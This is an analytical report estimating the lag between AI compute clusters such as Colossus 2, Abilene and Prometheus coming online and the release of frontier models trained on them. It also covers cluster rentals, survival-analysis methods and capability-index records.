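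Astra's lag is 342 days from the first building and 253 days from the second, plus the few days before subscribers got access. Some of the lag came from safety tests that OpenAI added after it concluded that the model's hacking abilities might reach the highest level in its risk framework. OpenAI has not disclosed how much time this added. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The company has not explained how it divided either between Abilene and other sites, but the description of a record training run makes the link to Abilene stronger than for GPT-5.5.

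### Colossus 2 and the wait for Grok 5

The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 have been running since 19 October 2025, but Grok 5, the model that SpaceX most clearly connects with the site, is still not public. In May, SpaceX stated in its S-1 filing that Grok 5 was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk said at an investment conference on 14 November 2025 that Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4. The company planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. A release on 31 March would have given a lag of 163 days, slightly shorter than Grok 3's. On 10 November 2026, Musk suggested that Grok 5 might need another two or three months.

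By 7 December 2026 the lag had reached 414 days. If Musk's latest estimate is right, the final lag will be 448 to 479 days, or about 15 to 16 months.

The company has trained several smaller models in the meantime. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported in June that it had finished training the base of Grok 4.5, though IT之家 says that Musk had announced this in May. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported its release on 9 July. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The table adds Musk's expected dates for the end of training and the status of Grok 4.8 from 新智元:

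| Model | Parameters | End of initial training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | May or early June 2026 | by 9 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 trillion | late July 2026 (expected) | 12 August 2026 |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | mid-September 2026 (expected) | still in beta on 7 December 2026 |

Grok 4.6 was released about three weeks after its initial training, while Grok 4.8 had still not been released after more than eleven weeks. Post-training is one source of the variation. Musk expected to release Grok 4.7 on 12 September but postponed it by a few days. According to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), the likely cause was that reinforcement learning had penalized long answers too heavily, so the model gave up on difficult tasks and checked its work poorly.

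The evidence that these smaller models were trained at Colossus 2 is indirect. On 8 April 2026 Musk said that the site was training seven models at once, including one with six trillion parameters and one with ten trillion. He did not say which of the two would become Grok 5. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user of Colossus 1, which makes Colossus 2 the most likely training site for the recent Grok models. But Anthropic began renting capacity only in May, so Grok 4.5 could have been trained partly at Colossus 1.

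If Grok 4.5 counts as the first model from Colossus 2, the delay is 263 days. But Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, half as many as Grok 3, which xAI trained on Colossus 1, so it may not have needed the new cluster. Grok 5 is a better test of the delay between Colossus 2 coming online and the release of a model that needs a cluster of its size.

Several things besides bring-up may have delayed Grok 5. The company spent six to eight months rewriting its training, reinforcement learning and model-serving software in C and C++. In August, Musk said the company planned to add all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years to Grok 5's training, so the plan was still changing nearly ten months after the cluster opened.

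SpaceX is also renting out many of its chips. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, with a reduced fee in May and June, according to the filing that Willison quotes. 新智元 puts the deal at about 325,000 GPUs, which would be roughly half of those at the two sites in mid-June. SpaceX can't train Grok 5 on the chips that serve Anthropic, though the income may well be worth more to it than releasing the model earlier.

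### The table of lags

The table collects the dates above. Sizes are in H100-equivalents on the first operational date unless the table lists a chip, and "by" means the cluster was already running on that date.

| Cluster | Size | First operational date | Model | Release date | Lag | Source of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer | 10,000 GPUs | by 19 May 2020 | GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 (limited) | unknown | Inferred from OpenAI's use of a Microsoft cluster |
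| OpenAI's A100 cluster | undisclosed | by 2 June 2022 | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | at least 285 days | Inferred from GPT-4's training dates |
| Meta's 24,000-GPU clusters | 24,000 H100s each | by end of 2023 | Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) | 23 July 2024 | at least 205 days | Meta's announcement of March 2024 |
| Colossus 1 | 25,000 | 11 August 2024 | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 190 days (168 from 2 September) | Hetzner |
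| Meta's large H100 cluster | 129,000 H100s | by 30 October 2024 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 5 April 2025 | at least 157 days | Zuckerberg's remark to investors |
| The same cluster | 129,000 H100s | by 30 October 2024 | Llama 4 Behemoth | never | none | Inferred from Zuckerberg's remark |
| Abilene | 127,000 | 26 September 2025 | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 209 days | OpenAI |
| Abilene | 127,000 | 26 September 2025 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 (limited) | 342 days | Axios |
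| Prometheus | 92,000 | 14 October 2025 | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 169 to 198 days | Lee and colleagues, for the Muse family |
| Prometheus | 92,000 | 14 October 2025 | Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | 363 days | Lee and colleagues |
| Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 19 October 2025 | Grok 4.5 | by 9 July 2026 | 263 days | Inferred from Musk's remark in April |
| Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 19 October 2025 | Grok 5 | unreleased on 7 December 2026 | more than 414 days | Willison |

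Epoch AI gives start dates for four of the clusters. The earliest plausible models trained on them are Muse Spark, Grok 3, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. The lags for these models range from 169 to 263 days, with a median of about 200 days, or six and a half months.

If the model must probably have had its largest training run on the cluster, the models are Grok 3, GPT-6 Astra, Muse Wonder and Grok 5. Their lags are 190, 342, 363 and more than 414 days. The median is

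(342 + 363) ÷ 2 = 352.5 days

or about eleven and a half months. Grok 5 already has the longest lag of the four, so its eventual release date cannot change this result, though it will change the average and the range. If SpaceX abandons the model, as Meta abandoned Behemoth, the median still stands.

The longer median is closer to the definition of the release lag. The shorter one is still useful for estimating when a cluster might first affect a public product, perhaps by adding a stage of reinforcement learning to a model trained on older chips.

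Both medians are rough because they come from only four clusters. Abilene, Prometheus and Colossus 2 opened within four weeks of one another with the same generation of Nvidia chips, so a problem with that generation could have delayed all of them. Musk's company accounts for two of the four. Epoch AI's start dates can also be wrong by months, and a later start for Prometheus would shorten both of its lags.

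The minimum lags for the older models are compatible with either median, because each cluster may have been running for months before the date in the table. GPT-4's minimum of 285 days is the most informative, because it suggests that lags of nine months or more are not new and that unusually difficult hardware does not fully explain the recent ones.

### Why some lags are longer

Part of the difference comes from how quickly each site grew after it opened. Colossus 1 reached its second listed capacity in 22 days, while Abilene needed 89 days, Prometheus 96 and Colossus 2 169. Starting the clock at that second phase brings the lags closer together:

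| Model | Lag from first capacity | Lag from second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 190 days | 168 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 342 days | 253 days |
| Muse Wonder | 363 days | 267 days |
| Grok 5, by 7 December 2026 | more than 414 days | more than 245 days |

Astra's lag is 152 days longer than Grok 3's when counted from first capacity, but 85 days longer when counted from the second phase, so slower growth of the site accounts for about 44% of the gap. For Muse Wonder, the share is 43%. If Grok 5 comes out in January or February 2027, as Musk's estimate implies, the median lag counted from the second phase will be 260 days.

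New hardware probably accounts for some of the rest. xAI filled Colossus 1 with H100s, which other companies had already used in large numbers, while Meta needed about a year to make its newer chips as reliable.

The delays do not show the expected benefit to later buyers of the same hardware. Meta took three weeks longer at Prometheus than OpenAI took at Abilene, and Musk's company is taking longer than either at Colossus 2. The three-week difference is well within the error of the start dates, so it is weak evidence. Grok 5's delay is far too long for dating errors to explain, but the software rewrite, the rentals and the model's size could easily add more time than any inherited firmware fixes save.

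Judging by Colossus 2, the delay depends heavily on the size of the model. The same company, probably using this cluster for both models, released one with 1.5 trillion parameters after 263 days but has not released one with at least six trillion after 414 days. With four times as many parameters, the larger model needs about four times as much compute to train on the same amount of text, if both use the same share of their parameters at each step. The company also has to divide its chips between the larger model and smaller ones that it can sell sooner. In April, the larger model was one of seven in training.

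Size alone does not determine the lag, since xAI produced Grok 3, with about three trillion parameters, in 190 days on a much smaller cluster. In 2024 xAI had one new site and one main model to train on it, while in 2026 it was dividing two sites among several of its own models and at least one large customer. GPT-5.5's 209-day lag may be short because OpenAI pretrained the model on older chips, in which case it is a poor guide to the lag for a model pretrained on a new cluster.

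## Clusters that cannot be matched to a model

Each of the four clusters behind the medians had one main developer when it opened, and that developer or its chip supplier later connected the cluster to a model in public. Google and Anthropic have not done this for any of their sites, although those sites have more capacity than the four measured clusters. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, with the later correction for Prometheus, gives these totals for the end of May 2026:

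| Sites | H100-equivalents running |
|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Colossus 2, Abilene and Prometheus | about 1.8 million |
| Google's own sites | about 1.6 million |
| Amazon sites that Anthropic uses | about 1.1 million |

The medians therefore cover only about 40% of the capacity in this comparison. The missing lags could be shorter for Google, which has long experience with its own chips and often expands existing sites in small steps, so bring-up should be easier. They could be longer for Anthropic, which has to make its software work on several kinds of chip.

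### Google's sites and Gemini

Epoch AI lists 17 Google sites, 13 of which were running by the end of May 2026, but does not name a user for any of them. The largest, at Pryor in Oklahoma, had 310,000 H100-equivalents, or 19% of Google's total. The 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training on groups of 8,960 of Google's own chips in several data centers, but does not name the data centers.

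When Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, 11 of the listed sites were running. The earliest had capacity from 11 August 2024 and the latest from 11 September 2025, so the lag could be anything from 68 to 464 days, depending on which site an analyst picks. A site's owner does not reliably identify the model either, because Anthropic also uses Google's chips, and a Google site may be used for Claude.

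### A dated estimate for New Carlisle

Anthropic has disclosed more about its hardware than about where it trained any particular model. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's share prospectus. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and uses its own software to assign jobs to them.

The New Carlisle site in Indiana belongs to Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic. Amazon says the cluster has nearly half a million Trainium2 chips and more than five times the computing power that Anthropic used to train its previous models. It says the cluster is for building and deploying "future versions of Claude", but doesn't name a model. Anthropic (2026) wrote in April that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, also without naming a model.

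Rainier is also larger than New Carlisle. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports that it extends over Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania, with a potential 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10²¹ operations per second. If these are 8-bit operations, the total is

1.3 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 657,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's table lists about 300,000 at the time at New Carlisle and 210,000 in Madison County, Mississippi. The remaining 150,000 or so could be in Pennsylvania, where the table lists no Amazon site.

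According to Albergotti, most of Rainier's chips served users. Anthropic trained on some of them in the evening and paused training during the day. If a third of New Carlisle's chips trained for ten hours a night, they would do as much work as about 42,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. The site's size alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of a training run there.

The start date is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that the first seven buildings were running by 23 June 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. The first confirmation came on 17 October, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. Measured from each date, the lags for the main candidates are:

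| Model | Release | Lag from 23 June 2025 | Lag from 17 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 98 days | released earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 154 days | 38 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 227 days | 111 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 351 days | 235 days |

Fable 5 is the best candidate. A cluster with five times as much computing power as before should lead to an unusually large model, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview, Fable 5's close relative, as a larger jump than most of its releases. The dates also fit, since staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview 246 days after the June start date, which leaves room for a pretraining run of several months.

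Rainier uses Amazon's Trainium chips, which makes it less certain that Anthropic pretrained Mythos Preview there. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, report that Anthropic uses Trainium to serve models and to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. They also report that Trainium has historically suited research training less well, because researchers keep changing their designs and need software that supports many of them. This matters less for a large pretraining run, which has a settled design. Still, Anthropic could have pretrained Mythos Preview on Google's chips and used Rainier only for later stages.

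A reasonable central estimate for New Carlisle is therefore 351 days, with a range of about five to fourteen months. The low end assumes that Opus 4.5 was the first model trained there. The high end assumes that it was Fable 5 and that the cluster started in April 2025, as DataCenterNews implies. The central estimate nearly matches the longer median for the measured clusters, but this only weakly supports that median, because both depend on choosing the first model that looks large enough to have needed the new cluster.

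### When a cluster changes users

xAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok. On 6 May 2026 SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that Anthropic would get access to the site, which had more than 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic took all of it, while Grok continued on Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had planned for revenue and usage to grow at an annual rate of tenfold in early 2026, but they grew at a rate of eightyfold.

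SpaceX had its own reasons to rent out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw the deal as a sign that Grok would not stay at the frontier.

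Colossus 2 has several users. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes how Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, used it for reinforcement learning on its Composer model, under an agreement that exchanged computing power for data and intellectual property. SpaceX later agreed to buy Cursor. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table names SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users. Reflection AI, a startup that builds open models, joined them in July, as Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, reported. The published terms for SpaceX's customers are:

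| Customer | Date agreed | Capacity | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 19 April 2026 | undisclosed, at Colossus 2 | data and intellectual property |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 |
| Google | 5 June 2026 | about 110,000 GPUs | $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 |
| Reflection AI | 22 June 2026 | undisclosed, at Colossus 2 | $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 |

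Anthropic's terms have since changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June, either side could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months, and Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. One agreement now allows notice from January 2027 and the other from March, so they could end in early April and at the end of May, respectively.

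Nobody has published how many GPUs Anthropic gets for the new price. The June price works out to about $3,800 per GPU a month, while Google is paying about $8,400, perhaps for newer chips. At those rates, $3.1 billion would pay for between 370,000 and 810,000 GPUs. Measured AI counts about 770,000 in SpaceX's three data centers around Memphis, so the estimate for Anthropic ranges from less than half of that total to slightly more than it.

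A forecast tied to one company can be badly wrong if the cluster's users change. When xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 in February 2025, an observer would naturally have expected a larger Grok model. Grok 5 is still unreleased, and the site has also supported Composer, Claude and Reflection's models. A forecaster could more safely predict that someone will have the capacity for a training run of a given size, and then divide the probability among the possible users.

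Matching a cluster to its new user's models may also fail if that user does not train there. Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 to serve its paying subscribers, so it may never train a Claude model on the cluster. The extra capacity could still speed up training elsewhere by freeing other chips.

Anthropic, the present tenant, could also leave. Under the June terms, an agreement could begin and end in about six months, about half the longer median lag. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the SpaceX agreements could end before Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives. The relationship could also grow. Musk said in November that Anthropic might seek another 10 GW, according to *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

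A database may not show that a cluster has changed users. Epoch AI's table lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in every row, even for 2024, when xAI was training Grok 3 there. An analyst who used that column to match the site to Fable 5 would get a lag of 667 days, instead of the 190 days for Grok 3. To avoid this error, a database needs start and end dates for each user.

### Training across several sites

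Even when a cluster's user is known, the largest site may not indicate the size of their largest training run. According to SemiAnalysis, Prometheus is a group of 27 data centers on six campuses. Five campuses are within 6 km of one another, and the sixth is 75 to 80 km away.

Distance matters because the chips wait for one another's results at each step. A signal crosses one region of Meta's network in 1 to 10 microseconds but takes at least 500 microseconds to travel 100 km through fibre. Developers can reduce the waiting by letting distant groups of chips work asynchronously, with each group continuing before it receives the latest results from the others. SemiAnalysis expects Meta to keep pretraining synchronized within one region and spread reinforcement learning much more widely, because separate attempts at a task require little communication.

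The relevant measure of capacity therefore depends on the stage of training. Pretraining depends mainly on how many chips a developer can closely connect, which may be fewer than the site has. Reinforcement learning can use chips at many sites, so a company without a record-breaking site could still run a very large amount of it.

However, a single pretraining run can span several data centers, as Google's synchronous training of Gemini 2.5 did. Google could, in principle, do the same at its three sites around Columbus, Ohio, which are within about 50 km of one another. In Epoch AI's table, the three sites together had about 517,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May 2026, two-thirds more than Pryor. There is no public evidence that Google has used them together for one run, but an analyst who looked only at Google's largest site would miss the possibility.

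Nearby sites can also be hard to combine. SpaceX reportedly had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, although they are just over 8 miles apart and light travels that far through fibre in about 65 microseconds. The mix of chips at Colossus 1 may have been the larger problem, since the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones. Measured AI says SpaceX is training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and at a third data center across the road, so counting those two buildings separately would understate the capacity available for the run.

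### Clusters still waiting for a model

Some clusters have no matching model because their developers have not finished one yet. The lag for such a cluster is longer than the time it has been running, but the final length is unknown, so statisticians call the observation censored. Dropping these clusters makes the average lag too short, because long lags are the most likely to be unfinished.

Suppose six clusters opened on different dates. Three produced models after 180, 240 and 360 days. The others have been running for 200, 300 and 420 days without producing one. The three finished lags have a median of 240 days and an average of 260. Counting the unfinished lags as if their models came out today raises the average to only 283 days, which is still too low.

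Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, makes better use of the unfinished cases. The standard Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of clusters, *S(t)*, that still have no model after *t* days:

*S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all release days up to t*

Here *dᵢ* is the number of releases on day *i*, and *nᵢ* is the number of clusters that had been observed for at least *i* days and had no release before day *i*. A censored cluster counts toward *nᵢ* until its observation ends.

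| Day | Clusters still under observation | What happens | Share still without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 6 | release | 5/6 = 83% |
| 200 | 5 | observation ends | 83% |
| 240 | 4 | release | 83% × 3/4 = 62.5% |
| 300 | 3 | observation ends | 62.5% |
| 360 | 2 | release | 62.5% × 1/2 = 31% |
| 420 | 1 | observation ends | 31% |

The share of clusters still without a model first falls below half on day 360, so the estimated median lag is 360 days, 1.5 times the median of the finished lags. Based on the table, a cluster that has already waited 300 days has about a 50% chance (31% ÷ 62.5%) of still having no model after day 360.

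With so few measured clusters, one more case can shift the result. Dropping Grok 5 would leave lags of 190, 342 and 363 days, which average 298 days. Keeping it as a censored case gives a median between 342 and 363 days, consistent with the earlier figure of 352.5 days.

The method assumes that clusters still waiting for a model to be released are otherwise similar to those whose models are already out. An abandoned project breaks this assumption because its model will never be released. If Behemoth counts as the model that Meta's H100 cluster was meant to produce, the analyst should treat that cluster's lag as infinite, which would raise the median lag of the resulting five cases to 363 days.

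No model has been matched to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which had been running for 419 days by 7 December 2026. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as its users. A model trained there may already be public without outsiders knowing where it was trained. Treating the site as censored at 419 days, meaning that no model trained there had been released by then, could therefore make the typical lag look too long.

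### The first, best or last model

A cluster can train several important models, and each gives a different interval. The interval to the first model shows when the cluster begins to affect public products. The interval to the best model may show more of what the cluster's full size made possible, but it tends to grow the longer an analyst watches, because a better model can always appear later. The interval to the last model shows how long the cluster stays useful at the frontier.

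Grok 3, trained on Colossus 1, was released 190 days after the cluster came online, and Grok 4 followed about eleven months after that same date. Grok 4 is the best and the last flagship model clearly connected with the site. Release lag is measured to the first flagship because later ones also reflect new algorithms, added chips and the developer's experience with the hardware.

Evidence about the last model trained on given hardware is better for chip designs than for individual clusters. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was one of the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For five designs beginning with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. For seven older designs, the median was 2.6 years.

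This measurement is also censored, because Epoch AI left out any chip used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it again. It identified 14 designs but calculated lifespans for 12, so the rule seems to have removed two. If both are recent designs, their eventual lifespans could raise or lower the recent group's median, but it would stay between 2.3 and 4.5 years.

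The 3.9-year median lifespan also starts at the chip's release rather than the cluster's opening. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, about two years before Colossus 1 opened, so a median lifespan would end in 2026, after about two years at that site.

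## Whether a larger cluster brings a larger jump in capability

To predict how good a model will be from the size of the cluster being built for it, a forecaster has to assume that a larger cluster leads to a larger training run and that a larger run leads to a better model. Both assumptions hold roughly over many years and many companies, but either can fail for a single cluster.

### How little computing goes into the final run

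AI companies use most of their research computing for work other than the run that produces a released model. They test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that never come out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share that final runs took at three companies:

| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
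|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of each model's training, using assumed chip prices and utilization, so the final runs' shares of spending are rough. They estimate that about 40% of MiniMax's training compute went to one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12%. Experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending.

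A training run can use a large part of a cluster and still account for a small share of the year's spending. A company that put 40% of its chips into one run for three months would use 10% of its yearly computing on it. That share can change from year to year. If a company's capacity grew fivefold while the final run's share fell from 20% to 10%, the final run would use only 2.5 times as much computing as before.

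### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet the final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, released that February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it used 6.6 × 10²⁵, about a fifteenth as much, but marks the estimate as speculative.

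The explanation is reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Before these models appeared in September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new techniques let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

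OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training takes many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and those experiments run more slowly on a large model. Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding, so OpenAI had reason to hurry and chose a smaller model.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and after that it could grow quickly only if the whole training budget did. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI later described the training run for GPT-6 Astra as its largest, which is consistent with that prediction.

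### When progress sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most convenient measure of how capable the models from these runs are. Its scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Epoch AI reports that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. No known cluster explains the change. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released on 12 September 2024, set the first record of the faster period. Colossus 1 had opened a month earlier, but it belonged to xAI, which did not release Grok 3 until five months after o1-mini.

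The date when frontier progress sped up is uncertain. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, when Meta released the first Llama 3 models. Meta had trained on new clusters by then, but the best of these models scored 122.6, below GPT-4's score from a year earlier, so they can't have sped up progress at the frontier.

OpenAI may have opened a cluster in 2024, at a date outsiders never established. Even so, larger final training runs are unlikely to have caused the faster progress. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, so compute was growing slowly when progress sped up.

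The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found it on three of four measures, but not on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have done little reinforcement learning in that setting. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up there would be hard to detect.

### Records and cluster openings

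If new clusters caused jumps, the first models trained on them should account for many of the largest gains. The table lists every record in Epoch AI's scores from September 2024 to August 2026. The distance from trend is a model's score minus the value of the trend line on its release date.

| Release | Record model | ECI | Gain over last record | Distance from trend | New cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
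| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | −0.7 | none known |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | +1.6 | none known |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 | Google sites, not named |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | +1.4 | none known |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | none known |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | −0.1 | none known |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 | −2.2 | none known |
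| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | −1.0 | Google sites, not named |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | +0.1 | none known |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 | −0.9 | none known |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 | +0.3 | none known |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 | +1.6 | Abilene, perhaps only for reinforcement learning |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | +0.5 | New Carlisle, unconfirmed |

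GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 accounted for 3.9 of the 32.5 points gained, or 12%, while the first two reasoning models accounted for 39%. GPT-5.5 Pro has the largest gain since o1, and the two tie for the greatest distance above the trend. These results are the best evidence in the table for a cluster effect, and that distance equals about six weeks of normal progress.

The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI may have had undisclosed clusters in the cases marked "none known". The trend line is also fitted to these same 13 scores, which keeps their distances from it small.

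Starting from the clusters instead gives a less flattering picture, because several of their first models set no record:

| Model | Cluster | ECI | Compared with the record at the time | Gain over the developer's previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Colossus 1 | 139.1 | −3.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta's large H100 cluster | 133.0 | −11.6 | 4.1 |
| Muse Spark | Prometheus | 152.6 | −6.0 | 19.5 |
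| GPT-5.5 Pro | Abilene | 161.7 | +3.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | New Carlisle, unconfirmed | 162.5 | +0.8 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | Colossus 2 | 153.9 | −8.6 | 1.8 |

A cluster's owner would have been more useful to a forecaster than its size. The records came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already at or near the frontier. Colossus 2 opened with more than twice the capacity of Abilene, yet Grok 4.5 scored almost eight points below GPT-5.5 Pro.

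Muse Spark's gain of 19.5 points covers a full year in which the trend rose by 14, so it beat the trend by only 5.5 points. Meta probably pretrained the model largely on its older chips, and much of the gain may have come from adopting reasoning methods that its rivals already used.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored 8.7 points higher. The trend rose by 10.1 points over the same period, so OpenAI's first model linked to Abilene was slightly below the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 11.4 points higher than GPT-5 Pro (the Pro versions use more computation on each answer), which is slightly above the trend even when measured from GPT-5's release in August. Whether GPT-5.5 was a jump therefore depends on the version compared, but both versions were within two points of the trend.

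GPT-6 Astra is a better test, since OpenAI's largest run took place at Abilene. In mid-August, the highest score was still Fable 5's from June, which was by then two points below the trend. Astra then scored 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That was a gain of 16 points over GPT-5 in thirteen months, compared with 15.2 on the trend. Astra's score was near the middle of the 90% prediction interval for a record model released that day, which ran from 162 to 170.8.

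Scores on individual tests moved far more unevenly. In OpenAI's own results, Astra scored 64.6% on a test of scientific research in software, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a life sciences test, the two scored almost the same, at 60.3% and 59.9%. Astra also trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering in Lee's breakdown of the index. For a forecaster interested in one ability, the average could understate or overstate the gain.

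A second index shows how much the choice of tests matters. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, put Astra six points above GPT-5.6 Sol in September. OpenAI's announcement printed results from an earlier version of the index, in which the two models were 0.3 points apart.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and it scored five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The first Astra had scored six points above Sol, though the index may have changed in between. About eleven weeks between the Astra releases is short for a new pretraining run unless OpenAI had started one before September, so an upgrade may have added nearly as much as the record run did.

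By then GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were at the top of the ECI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 4 November switch to a new statistical method for the index, so later scores may not be comparable with the ones above.

### The case for methods

Two DeepSeek models allow something close to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which adds reasoning training to the same base model, 25 days later. R1 scored 139.7, 6.6 points above V3's 133.1, which equals nearly six months of progress at the current trend. DeepSeek made this gain without a larger pretraining run or a new generation of chips.

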